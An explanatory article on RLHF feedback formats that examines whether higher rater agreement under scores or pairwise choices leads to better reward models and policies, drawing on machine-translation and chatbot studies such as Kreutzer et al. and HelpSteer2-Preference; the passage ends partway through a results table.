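# Whether a feedback format that makes raters agree more also gives better reward models and policies

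## How ratings become a reward model and then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it because the qualities they want in a response, such as clarity or tact, are hard to express as a formula, but a person who sees two responses can often tell which is better. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into three stages. First, people give feedback on a model's responses. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate that feedback by giving any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that score higher.

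A feedback format is the form in which a developer asks raters to answer, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between two responses. Raters agree more often under some formats than others. Measuring agreement only requires a second person to rate the same items, while training a policy to see how it performs takes far more work. Developers may therefore be tempted to pick the format with the highest agreement and assume that it will also produce the best reward model and policy.

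### One prompt, three formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is just "eight minutes." Response B is a paragraph with times for soft, medium and hard yolks and a tip about cooling the egg.

Under the first format, a rater scores each response on its own from 1 to 5, and gives A a 3 and B a 4. This produces two training records, each with the prompt, one response and its score. Under a forced choice, the rater sees both responses and must pick one. She picks B, which produces one record, a preference pair containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Under the third format, she also rates how much better the winner is. She marks 4 on a 5-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", which produces the same preference pair with a strength attached. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, also describes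 an 8-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which rules out a tie because it has an even number of points.

Scores can be converted into choices, but the original scores can't be recovered from them. If response A scores 3 and response B scores 4, B is the winner of the pair, while equal scores yield no pair. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, supplied pairs in roughly this way, matching the top-scored response with a randomly picked lower-scored one. Much of what raters record is not used in training. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep scores as side information, and Anthropic's early work reduced its eight levels to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. When ratings are reduced this way, the extra levels can affect the result only by changing which response the rater prefers.

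Now add a second, harsher rater, who scores A at 2 and B at 3. The two raters disagree on both scores, but they both prefer B. If they choose between the answers instead of scoring them, they agree completely, though neither has changed their opinion. The choice removes the effect of the second rater's harshness, which is probably welcome, but it also removes any record of whether either answer was good.

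### Fitting the reward model

With scores, the usual approach is regression. The reward model predicts a number for each response, and training reduces the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

If the model predicts 3.5 for A and 3.8 for B, the first rater's scores of 3 and 4 give a squared-error loss of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and the second rater's scores of 2 and 3 give 2.25 + 0.64 = 2.89. When several people score the same response, the prediction that minimizes the loss is the average of their scores, so a harsh rater lowers the prediction even when all the raters rank the responses the same way.

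Choices need a different loss, because the data contain no target number. The standard one comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, which makes the chance of preferring B depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives response B a reward of 1.2 and response A a reward of 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater prefers B and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if she prefers A. Training then widens the gap with a correction proportional to 0.31 after the expected label, or narrows it with a correction proportional to 0.69 after the unexpected one. A mistaken label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore changes the model more than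 a correct label does.

Only the gap matters here. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same loss, so a Bradley-Terry reward has no absolute meaning in the way that "4 out of 5" does. The gap also has a direct connection with agreement. If 69 of 100 raters prefer B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln(69/31), or 0.8. If a new format moved the vote to 95 against 5, the best gap would be ln(95/5), about 2.9. Higher agreement thus tells the reward model that B is better by a wider margin, and whether that is true depends on why the votes moved. (Most datasets have too few votes per pair to show this directly, but a similar averaging goes on across pairs that resemble one another.)

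Developers who want to keep the stated strength can add it to the loss. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, describe a margin term, which Meta used for the reward model of Llama 2 in 2023:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − α·m)

Here m is larger for a stronger preference, and α scales it. When α·m is 0.5, the egg pair's loss rises from 0.37 to 0.55, and training pushes the two rewards further apart than it would if the rater had only picked the better response.

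### From reward model to policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ji and colleagues give the usual objective:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, normally the policy before this stage. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on a limited set of responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's writing departs from them.

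Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes this use of a reward model as a replacement for a person who would otherwise choose among the candidates. For this use, the reward model only needs to order the top responses correctly.

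Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the reinforcement-learning objective above, whose ideal solution mathematicians can write down exactly: the policy's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that equation gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

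r(response) = β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

Say β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of response B by 3 and lowered that of A by 5, relative to the reference model. The scaled gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, as in the earlier example. DPO in this form takes preference pairs, so a developer who has collected scores must first convert them into pairs.

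### Where people still do the rating

AI judges now supply many of the labels that people used to give, mainly because they are cheaper. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI one less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. If that is even roughly right, high agreement among AI judges is weak evidence of quality, because a consistent bias also produces agreement. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge's bias as any departure of its preference probabilities from human ones, so human preferences remain the standard.

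Human ratings still enter training in at least two ways. Some are used fairly directly. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, and Lambert cites 2025 research in which the best mixture of human and AI feedback sent hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Other ratings are used to train the judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes a judge that reads two responses, reasons about them in writing, scores each from 1 to 5 and then ranks the pair on a 6-point scale. Its training data combined synthetic safety examples with human preferences, some of them from the collection behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples. NVIDIA trained the judge by penalising the absolute difference between its numbers and those in the data,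 then used it as the source of reward for the policy. The format the human raters used therefore reached the policy through the judge. How much human data the leading models use overall is not public.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance would produce. Suppose two raters make the same 100 forced choices:

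| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 picks A** | 40 | 10 |
| **Rater 1 picks B** | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.75. Rater 1 picks A half the time and rater 2 picks A 55% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick A on 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of the pairs and both pick B on 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, which makes 0.50 in all. Then:

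kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This correction for chance matters a good deal when comparing formats, because raters who spread their answers evenly match by luck 20% of the time on five scores and 50% of the time on a forced choice between two options. If raw agreement rose from 45% with scores to 70% with choices, kappa would rise only from 0.31 to 0.40.

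Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a 5-point scale the penalty for 1 against 5 is sixteen times the penalty for 3 against 4. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Because it gives credit for near misses, a weighted kappa for scores is not directly comparable with an unweighted kappa for choices.

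Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and handles missing ratings, so it suits projects where each person sees only part of the data. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings (same or different for choices, squared difference for scores), and the expected disagreement comes from pooling everyone's ratings.

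These statistics all compare different people, whereas intra-rater agreement measures how often one person gives the same answer when judging the same item again later. It helps explain low agreement between raters. If two raters reliably repeat their own judgments but disagree with each other, they probably want different things from a response. Raters who cannot repeat their own judgments are closer to guessing.

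Developers often don't publish statistics on how much their raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health AI, cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most of their methods sections.

### Two links

The claim that a feedback format is better because raters agree more when using it depends on two separate assumptions. The first is that labels with higher agreement produce a reward model that scores responses more accurately. The second is that more accurate scores produce a policy that gives better responses.

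The first link can fail because agreement compares raters with each other, not with the quality the developer cares about. If every rater picked the longer response, they would all choose B in the egg question, agreement would be perfect, and the reward model would learn to reward length. Agreement can also rise because the new format discards information, as it did with the harsh rater, or because the collection contains more pairs with an obvious winner. Low agreement can do little damage if the mistakes are random and there are enough pairs for them to cancel out.

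The second link, from reward model to policy, is weaker than it looks, because developers usually judge a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this an objective mismatch, since the reward model is trained to classify preferences and its training does not account for the quality of the policy that will later use it. The policy also writes new responses, which may differ greatly from the held-out ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a mild case of this problem. During reinforcement learning, the responses rapidly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The judge did not score that reasoning, so better agreement about the final answers would not have prevented the growth, and NVIDIA's engineers had to add a separate control on length.

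DPO combines the two steps by training the policy directly on the labels. Because there is no separate reward model to inspect, a developer who wants to know whether the feedback format helped has to look at the policy's responses.

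## Scores against pairwise choices in machine translation: a test of the whole chain

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected 1-to-5 scores and pairwise choices for the same translations, trained a reward model on each set, and used each reward model to train a translation system. They concluded that more reliable ratings produce a better reward model and, through it, a better policy. Their results favour one format, but give little reason to think that rater agreement explains the difference.

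### The design

The policy was a neural network trained to translate German into English on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text. The researchers wanted to improve its translations of TED talks. They took 400 German sentences from the talks and translated each with two systems, the general one and a version already adapted to TED. They chose sentences whose two translations were nearly the same length but had very different automatic quality scores. Because the lengths were similar, a preference for longer translations is unlikely to explain the results.

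Sixteen university students scored the resulting 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 students saw the same translations as 400 pairs, and for each pair they chose the better one or marked "no preference". All 30 students were fluent in both languages, and none saw a human reference translation. In both tasks a quarter of the material appeared twice so the researchers could measure intra-rater agreement. Because different people did the two tasks, any difference between the formats could be partly due to differences between the groups.

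### Agreement between the raters

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.231 for scores and 0.239 for choices, so the formats were practically level. The researchers then standardised each rater's scores:

standardised score = (score − rater's average score) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

Subtracting each rater's average turns both raters' scores for the egg answers into −0.5 and +0.5, so they no longer disagree. Unlike a forced choice, standardising removes harshness after the ratings are collected and keeps information about how far apart the translations were. It only works if the raters judged comparable material, since a rater who happened to get poor translations would otherwise look harsh.

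Standardising the scores raised their alpha to 0.282, which was significantly higher than for the raw scores but not significantly higher than for choices. Raters were somewhat more consistent with themselves when making choices (mean alpha 0.509) than when giving scores (0.401), but individuals varied so much that this difference was not significant either (p = 0.16).

Next, the researchers dropped the raters who were least consistent with themselves. Alpha rose to 0.506 among the 8 remaining scorers and to 0.391 among the 5 remaining choosers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) later cited these figures as evidence that people score translations more reliably than they compare them. I am wary of that reading.

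Scores had the higher alpha when raters were filtered by self-consistency, but the cut-offs differed (0.49 for scorers, 0.66 for choosers). When the researchers instead kept all the raters and dropped the translations they disagreed on most, choices had the higher alpha, at 0.352 against 0.324 for scores.

Raters also judged translations differently in the two formats. Kreutzer's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), gives the example of a German passage that begins "I have a plan for that" and goes on to describe the plan. The general system translated only the opening sentence. That may look acceptable on its own, but the omission is obvious beside a complete translation. A developer can't tell from agreement statistics which judgment to prefer.

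### From ratings to reward models and policies

For scores, the researchers trained the reward model by regression on the average standardised score. For choices, they used the Bradley-Terry loss, with the fraction of raters who preferred each translation as the target. They also trained both kinds of reward model on simulated feedback, computed from an automatic score that is always the same for the same translation.

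They tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations using translation error rate (TER), which is the number of word edits needed to make a translation match a human one, divided by the length of the human one. A lower TER is better, so a good reward model's scores have a strong negative correlation with TER. They tested the policies with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

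| Feedback | Inter-rater alpha | Reward model's correlation with TER | Policy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 27.0 |
| Scores, standardised | 0.282 | −0.219 | 28.1 |
| Choices | 0.239 | −0.131 | 27.8 |
| Scores, consistent raters only | 0.506 | −0.234 | 28.1 |
| Choices, consistent raters only | 0.391 | −0.126 | not reported |
| Simulated scores | – | −0.257 | 28.2 |
| Simulated choices | – | −0.131 | 27.8 |

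Scores gave the better reward model and the better policy. The difference of 0.3 BLEU is small but larger than the variation between training runs. Both gains are modest compared with the 34.3 BLEU that the same system reached after training on human translations of TED talks.

### Whether agreement explains the difference

The simulated feedback is the best evidence against the researchers' explanation. It involves no raters and so no disagreement, yet scores still beat choices by 28.2 to 27.8 on BLEU, the measure used to grade the policy. Some other difference between the formats is therefore enough to produce the gap. Removing all rater error from the scores raised the policy only from 28.1 to 28.2. Even that comparison favours the simulation, because its scores were a sentence-level version of BLEU.

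One likely cause is that scoring provided more information. Each scorer gave 800 judgments, while each chooser gave 400 for the same translations. Kreutzer similarly argues in her thesis that a reward model has to work out the quality of two translations from a single choice, whereas with scoring it gets a separate score for each.

Another possible explanation is that pairwise choices don't record the overall level of quality, so a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can rate every translation of one sentence too high and every translation of another too low without any penalty. These errors count in the TER test, which ranked translations of different sentences together. They could also have disturbed the policy's training, because the researchers compared each reward with a running average across sentences. Comparing rewards only between translations of the same sentence might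 have narrowed the gap between the formats.

Filtering the raters is a second test because it changes agreement without changing the format. For scores, filtering raised alpha from 0.282 to 0.506, but the reward model improved only slightly and the policy stayed at 28.1. For pairwise choices, alpha also rose sharply, but the reward model got slightly worse.

The loss of raters may explain this. The reward models learned from averages over all the raters, and an average over fewer people cancels less random error. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives a rough estimate of how reliable such an average is, if the raters' errors are independent:

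reliability of the average = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

Here k is the number of raters. For scores, going from 16 raters to 8 better ones raises the estimate from 0.86 to 0.89. For choices, going from 14 to 5 lowers it from 0.81 to 0.76. The reward models changed in the same directions, but by amounts small enough to be chance. A developer who averages many ratings per item should therefore care about the reliability of the average, which can fall even when individual raters agree more.

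The study doesn't rule out that agreement matters. To keep the reward models from overfitting, the researchers drew about 80% of the training batches from a separate set of 90,000 translations with automatic scores. Better human ratings could affect only the remaining fifth, so even a large improvement might have had little visible effect. The researchers also didn't report results for a policy trained with the automatic scores alone, or with shuffled human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the raters. In her thesis, Kreutzer writes that the general relation between reliability and later improvements "remains open".

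Choshen and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving every translation the same reward improved BLEU about as much as giving informative rewards, which raises the doubt that the content of the rewards mattered at all. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a system being adapted to a new domain, as in the 2018 study. A constant reward raised BLEU by at most about 0.1, while informative rewards raised it by several points. This makes it more plausible that the 2018 policies learned from their reward models, but it doesn't separate the effect of the human part of those rewards from that of the automatic part.

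### The eBay ratings

The researchers became interested in reliability after an earlier attempt to improve a translation system with user ratings failed. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings by eBay users of about 69,000 product titles translated from English into Spanish. The system scored 28.4 BLEU before training directly on the ratings and 28.2 after. Training on the same ratings shuffled at random among the translations gave the same score, so the system had learned nothing useful from them.

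The method worked with simulated, error-free scores for product titles, reaching 30.2 BLEU, and shuffling those scores removed the gain. The problem therefore seemed to lie in the users' ratings, and the later study attributed it to their unreliability. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their kappa was only 0.12, and their average scores did not correlate with the users' (−0.05).

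The eBay team also doubted that the stars measured translation quality, since users might have been rating the product, its photo or the purchase. One title for bean seeds averaged one star from users and 4.66 from the experts. If users were rating something other than the translation, closer agreement among them would not have improved the translations. The experts barely agreed with one another, so we can't tell from their scores whether this problem mattered more than the unreliability of the stars.

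The team also asked three annotators to agree or disagree with users' ratings. Kappa was 0.45, far higher than for the experts' own star ratings, but the annotators were answering a different question, and their agreement did not improve the star ratings.

Search behaviour was more useful. When a user searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded words in the title that matched the search. This raised a measure of overlap between titles and searches to 68.1, from 63.2 for a system trained on the logged translations without that reward. No rater had to judge a translation, so there was no inter-rater agreement to maximise. The signal helped because it was closely tied to the team's goal of producing titles that used the customers' own words.

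### Later work on translation

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison in translation with current models. The 2018 systems predate large language models, and the reward models were trained on ratings of only 800 translations. The researchers graded the policies with automatic metrics, which can give a good translation a low score for using different words from the reference. The result is therefore a poor guide to how large the difference between formats would be today, including for chatbot responses.

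The nearest follow-up, *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), compared two other formats, with ten annotators either marking the wrong words in a translation or correcting them. Kreutzer reports in her thesis that the annotators agreed less when marking, but that training on either kind of feedback improved the translation system. Marking also took much less effort, so a developer who chose by agreement alone would have picked the more laborious format.

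More recent studies have looked at parts of the chain. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators treated errors in two translations more consistently when they saw the translations side by side than when they saw them separately. In *FiRE* (2026), three annotators compared translations on stated criteria and reached kappas of 0.57 to 0.81. Its developers credit both the pairwise format and the explicit criteria, so it is unclear how much the format contributed. *Remedy* (2025) combines the formats by turning human scores into preference pairs for a reward model. It drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 25 points on a 100-point scale, treating such translations as equally good.

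The original ratings are public, in Heidelberg University's *HumanMT* collection. Researchers could use them to train a modern reward model on each format, with equal numbers of judgments and no automatic scores mixed in. This would test the explanations that the 2018 experiment could not separate.

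## Scores against pairwise choices for chatbot responses

A chatbot response can be good for many unrelated reasons, so changing the feedback format can alter what raters reward more than it can in translation. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, compared scores with pairwise choices for the same chatbot responses and trained reward models and policies on the results. The format made some difference in both studies, but neither linked that difference to how well the raters agreed.

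### Scores and choices that conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, to write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then gave the responses 24,600 scores from 1 to 7, rating one at a time, and made 46,500 pairwise choices between them. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded it as "equal" if the model's choice changed with the order.

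Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated 500 of the same pairs. Thirteen people scored the responses, and another thirteen chose between them or marked them as equal. Four people rated each item.

The researchers converted the scores into choices, recording tied scores as "equal", and checked whether the two formats gave the same result for each pair:

| Result for a pair | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
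|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give "equal" | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one format gives "equal" | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The bottom two rows add up to the reported conflict of roughly 60% (59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5). Most of it comes from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. The two formats gave opposite preferences for only one in seven of the pairs rated by people.

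Rater inconsistency probably explains much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within each format by comparing a fourth person's answer with the combined answer of the other three. Scores differed by an average of 1.08 points on the 7-point scale. For choices, the agreement rate was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Because these are different measures, we can't use them to determine which format had higher agreement.

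The 62.7% is also only about 8 percentage points above chance. Someone who answered at random, but used each option as often as the combined answers did, would score about 55% under the half-credit rule. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.627 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549), or about 0.17.

Applying the half-credit rule to the human column of the table gives 27.3 + 13.3 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. The scores from one group matched the choices from another about as well as one chooser matched three other choosers. This comparison slightly overstates how well the formats agree, because the 63.1% compares combined answers with combined answers, and these contain less random error than one person's answer. Even so, the 60% can't be attributed to format alone.

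Some of the conflict may still be a real effect of format. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", with strict rules about length and wording. Neither response contained a blank. The first was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and the second was a rambling story about two people and an orange. Three scorers gave the question 4, 4 and 5, and three others gave the story 2, 1 and 2 for breaking the rules. Yet two of the three choosers preferred the story, one because the question was boring. The paper's abstract describes an opposite case, in which scorers favoured the denser response and choosers the more accurate one, so the examples don't show a consistent bias in either format.

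The researchers also tried a third format, in which the rater sees both responses and scores each one. After conversion, these scores conflicted with the separately collected ones on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the responses together may therefore change a rater's judgment even when the rater still gives scores, though random error could again explain some of the conflicts.

### Policies judged in both formats

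Bansal and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they trained their reward models on GPT-3.5's labels. Agreement between human raters therefore can't explain how the reward models performed. They trained one reward model on the scores by regression. They trained the other on the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, after dropping the 47% of pairs that GPT-3.5 had marked as equal.

Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to 553 new instructions. Human judges compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, once by scoring and once by choosing. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over a single Alpaca response picked at random:

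| Policy | Judged by choices | Judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, reward model trained on scores | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Best of 64, reward model trained on choices | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Training on choices gave a 5.9-point lead when the judges also made choices, and training on scores gave a 0.7-point lead when the judges gave scores. With 553 instructions, the standard error of the difference between two policies is at most about 3 points, so the lead for choices is about twice its standard error, while the lead for scores could easily be chance.

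The reversal is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In a repeat with smaller reward models, the policy trained on scores beat the policy trained on choices by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored the responses, but lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 chose between them. To check whether the different loss functions were responsible, the researchers converted the scores into pairs and trained both reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy trained on scores still won when the judge gave scores (46% to 42%) and lost when it made choices (45% to 47.3%), so the labels seem to be the cause.

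A likely explanation is that raters weigh the qualities of a response differently in each format. If they penalise a broken instruction more when they see a response on its own, a reward model trained on their scores will learn to penalise it heavily too. Best-of-64 selection then favours responses without that fault, and judges who also give scores will rate those responses highly, whereas judges who choose between two responses may care more about which is livelier. The effect should be strongest when the same AI model supplies both the training labels and the final judgments, which fits the clearer reversal with GPT-3.5.

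Ties also make the policies look more alike under scoring, because separate scores tie more often than direct choices do and each tie counts as half a win. The extra ties move the win rates closer to 50%, but they can't reverse a difference between policies.

In many popular chatbot tests, a judge chooses between two responses. These tests may favour a policy trained on such choices even if users would not, which complicates comparisons between feedback formats.

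### The same raters using both formats

NVIDIA's researchers had the same people use both formats, which avoided one weakness of both Bansal's study and the translation experiment. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores for 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. About 1,000 annotators, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

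After scoring both responses, the annotators compared them using six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", coded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and tested them against the scores.

The scores and choices matched far better than in Bansal's study. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. This is unsurprising, because an annotator who has just scored one response 1 and the other 4 is unlikely to prefer the first. The choices added detail where the scores tied, since annotators still had an overall preference in 45.5% of those pairs.

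### How the agreement figures rose

Quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness scores was initially 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, reviewed the annotations, and removed those from annotators who were untrusted or often disagreed with others. When a response had up to five scores, they kept the three that agreed most. These steps raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping about another 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, raised it to 0.791. In total, the team discarded about half of the annotations.

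For preferences, kappa was initially 0.489. The researchers again kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three differed by more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, 22% of the total, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

Suppose five annotators compare the two answers to the egg question from earlier and give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three most similar scores are 2, 2 and 1, so the dataset records that B is better with a strength of 2. Filtering has removed the two scores that favoured A, which turns a three-to-two split into a unanimous one. The rise in kappa after filtering is therefore not evidence that the annotators found either format easier to use consistently.

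The written guidelines probably also added some agreement. NVIDIA required annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, so annotators who followed the rule would agree on such pairs mainly because of that instruction.

### Reward models trained on each format

The researchers trained every reward model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used regression for the helpfulness scores and three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss for the preferences. The plain version uses only which response won. The other two also use the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version is Meta's loss from earlier with α set to 1, while NVIDIA's researchers devised the scaled version:

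margin loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the annotators agree that egg answer B is "better", so m is 2, and the reward model scores B 0.8 higher than the other answer. The plain loss is 0.37, the margin loss is 1.46 and the scaled loss is 0.74. If training widens the gap to 3, the margin loss falls to 0.31 and the scaled loss to 0.10.

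The margin loss treats one step on the rating scale as one unit of reward, which may not be the right size. The scaled loss weights each pair by the strength of the preference, without requiring a particular gap in reward. This has the same effect as showing the model a "better" pair twice and a "much better" pair three times. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is also less sensitive to labelling mistakes, because people make more of them on slight preferences, which count for less.

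They measured the reward models' pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. The overall result is the average across four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training method | Information used | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Which response won | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | Winner and strength | 91.5 |
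| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Winner and strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | Scores, winner and strength | 93.7 |

The differences are small, so it helps to estimate how much they could vary by chance. If all the tasks counted equally, the standard error of a 93% result would be:

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 2,985) = 0.0047, or about 0.5 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent results is √2 times that of a single result, or about 0.7 points, so a difference would need to be about 1.3 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. The difference needed is probably somewhat smaller, because the models answered the same tasks and would get many of the same ones wrong. But RewardBench gives extra weight to tasks in the smaller categories, which makes the average less precise.

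By this estimate, the 0.3-point difference between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry is too small to show which is better. The combined model's 0.7-point lead over regression could also be due to chance. Plain Bradley-Terry's 1.5-point deficit is more likely to be real, but it is barely above the threshold.

The formula also doesn't account for variation in training. The researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of the model from each run, and reported the highest RewardBench result. Choosing the best version on the test itself makes all the scores higher than they would be on new tasks. When the researchers removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the combined model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This drop is larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry, though the researchers reasonably treat it as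 minor.

### Why this is not a clean test of agreement

At face value, the results count against choosing a feedback format by how much raters agree. After filtering, preferences had a higher kappa than scores (0.878 against 0.791), but the best reward model trained on preferences did no better than the one trained on scores. Before filtering, the two kappas were almost the same.

But the two kappas are computed on different scales, one on scores from 0 to 4 and the other on preferences from −3 to 3 with no zero. Removing the pairs with an average near zero also leaves a larger share of pairs at the two ends of the scale. This raises the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa even if the remaining annotators are no more precise.

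The amount of training data differed as well. The regression model was trained for two passes over about 95% of the 21,362 scored responses, while the Bradley-Terry models were trained for one pass over 6,766 pairs because a second pass led to overfitting. The annotators always scored the responses before choosing between them, so the study can't show how well they would have agreed if they had only made choices.

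Changing the loss is more informative, because it doesn't change the labels or their kappa. Switching from the plain to the scaled Bradley-Terry loss raised the RewardBench score by 1.2 points, about as much as any difference between the formats. The plain loss also doesn't use preference strength, although the kappa of 0.878 measures agreement on both strength and direction. For a developer who plans to discard the strengths, agreement on the winners alone is the more relevant measure.

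### What filtering and format did further along

An appendix to the paper reports a more direct test of filtering, using the combined model. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread annotations, the model's RewardBench result fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the annotations for each pair instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3.

With the same format and annotators, the more consistent labels gave the better reward model. This is the study's best evidence that agreement matters, but it is modest because the total change of 1.4 points is close to the threshold for chance and the researchers again picked each model by its RewardBench result. Filtering also removes the most disputed pairs, so the gain may come from the changed mix of pairs rather than from more accurate labels on those that remain.

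The main text uses only the best reward model for reinforcement learning, but another appendix compares policies trained on the two formats. The researchers ran DPO once on the collected preferences and once on pairs made from the helpfulness scores. The two sets were probably similar in size, as the same conversion had produced 7,221 training pairs in the original *HelpSteer2* paper. GPT-4-Turbo judged the policies on three tests. In MT Bench, it scores each response from 1 to 10, while in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, it compares each response with another model's.

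| Policy | MT Bench (scores) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (comparisons) | Arena Hard (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
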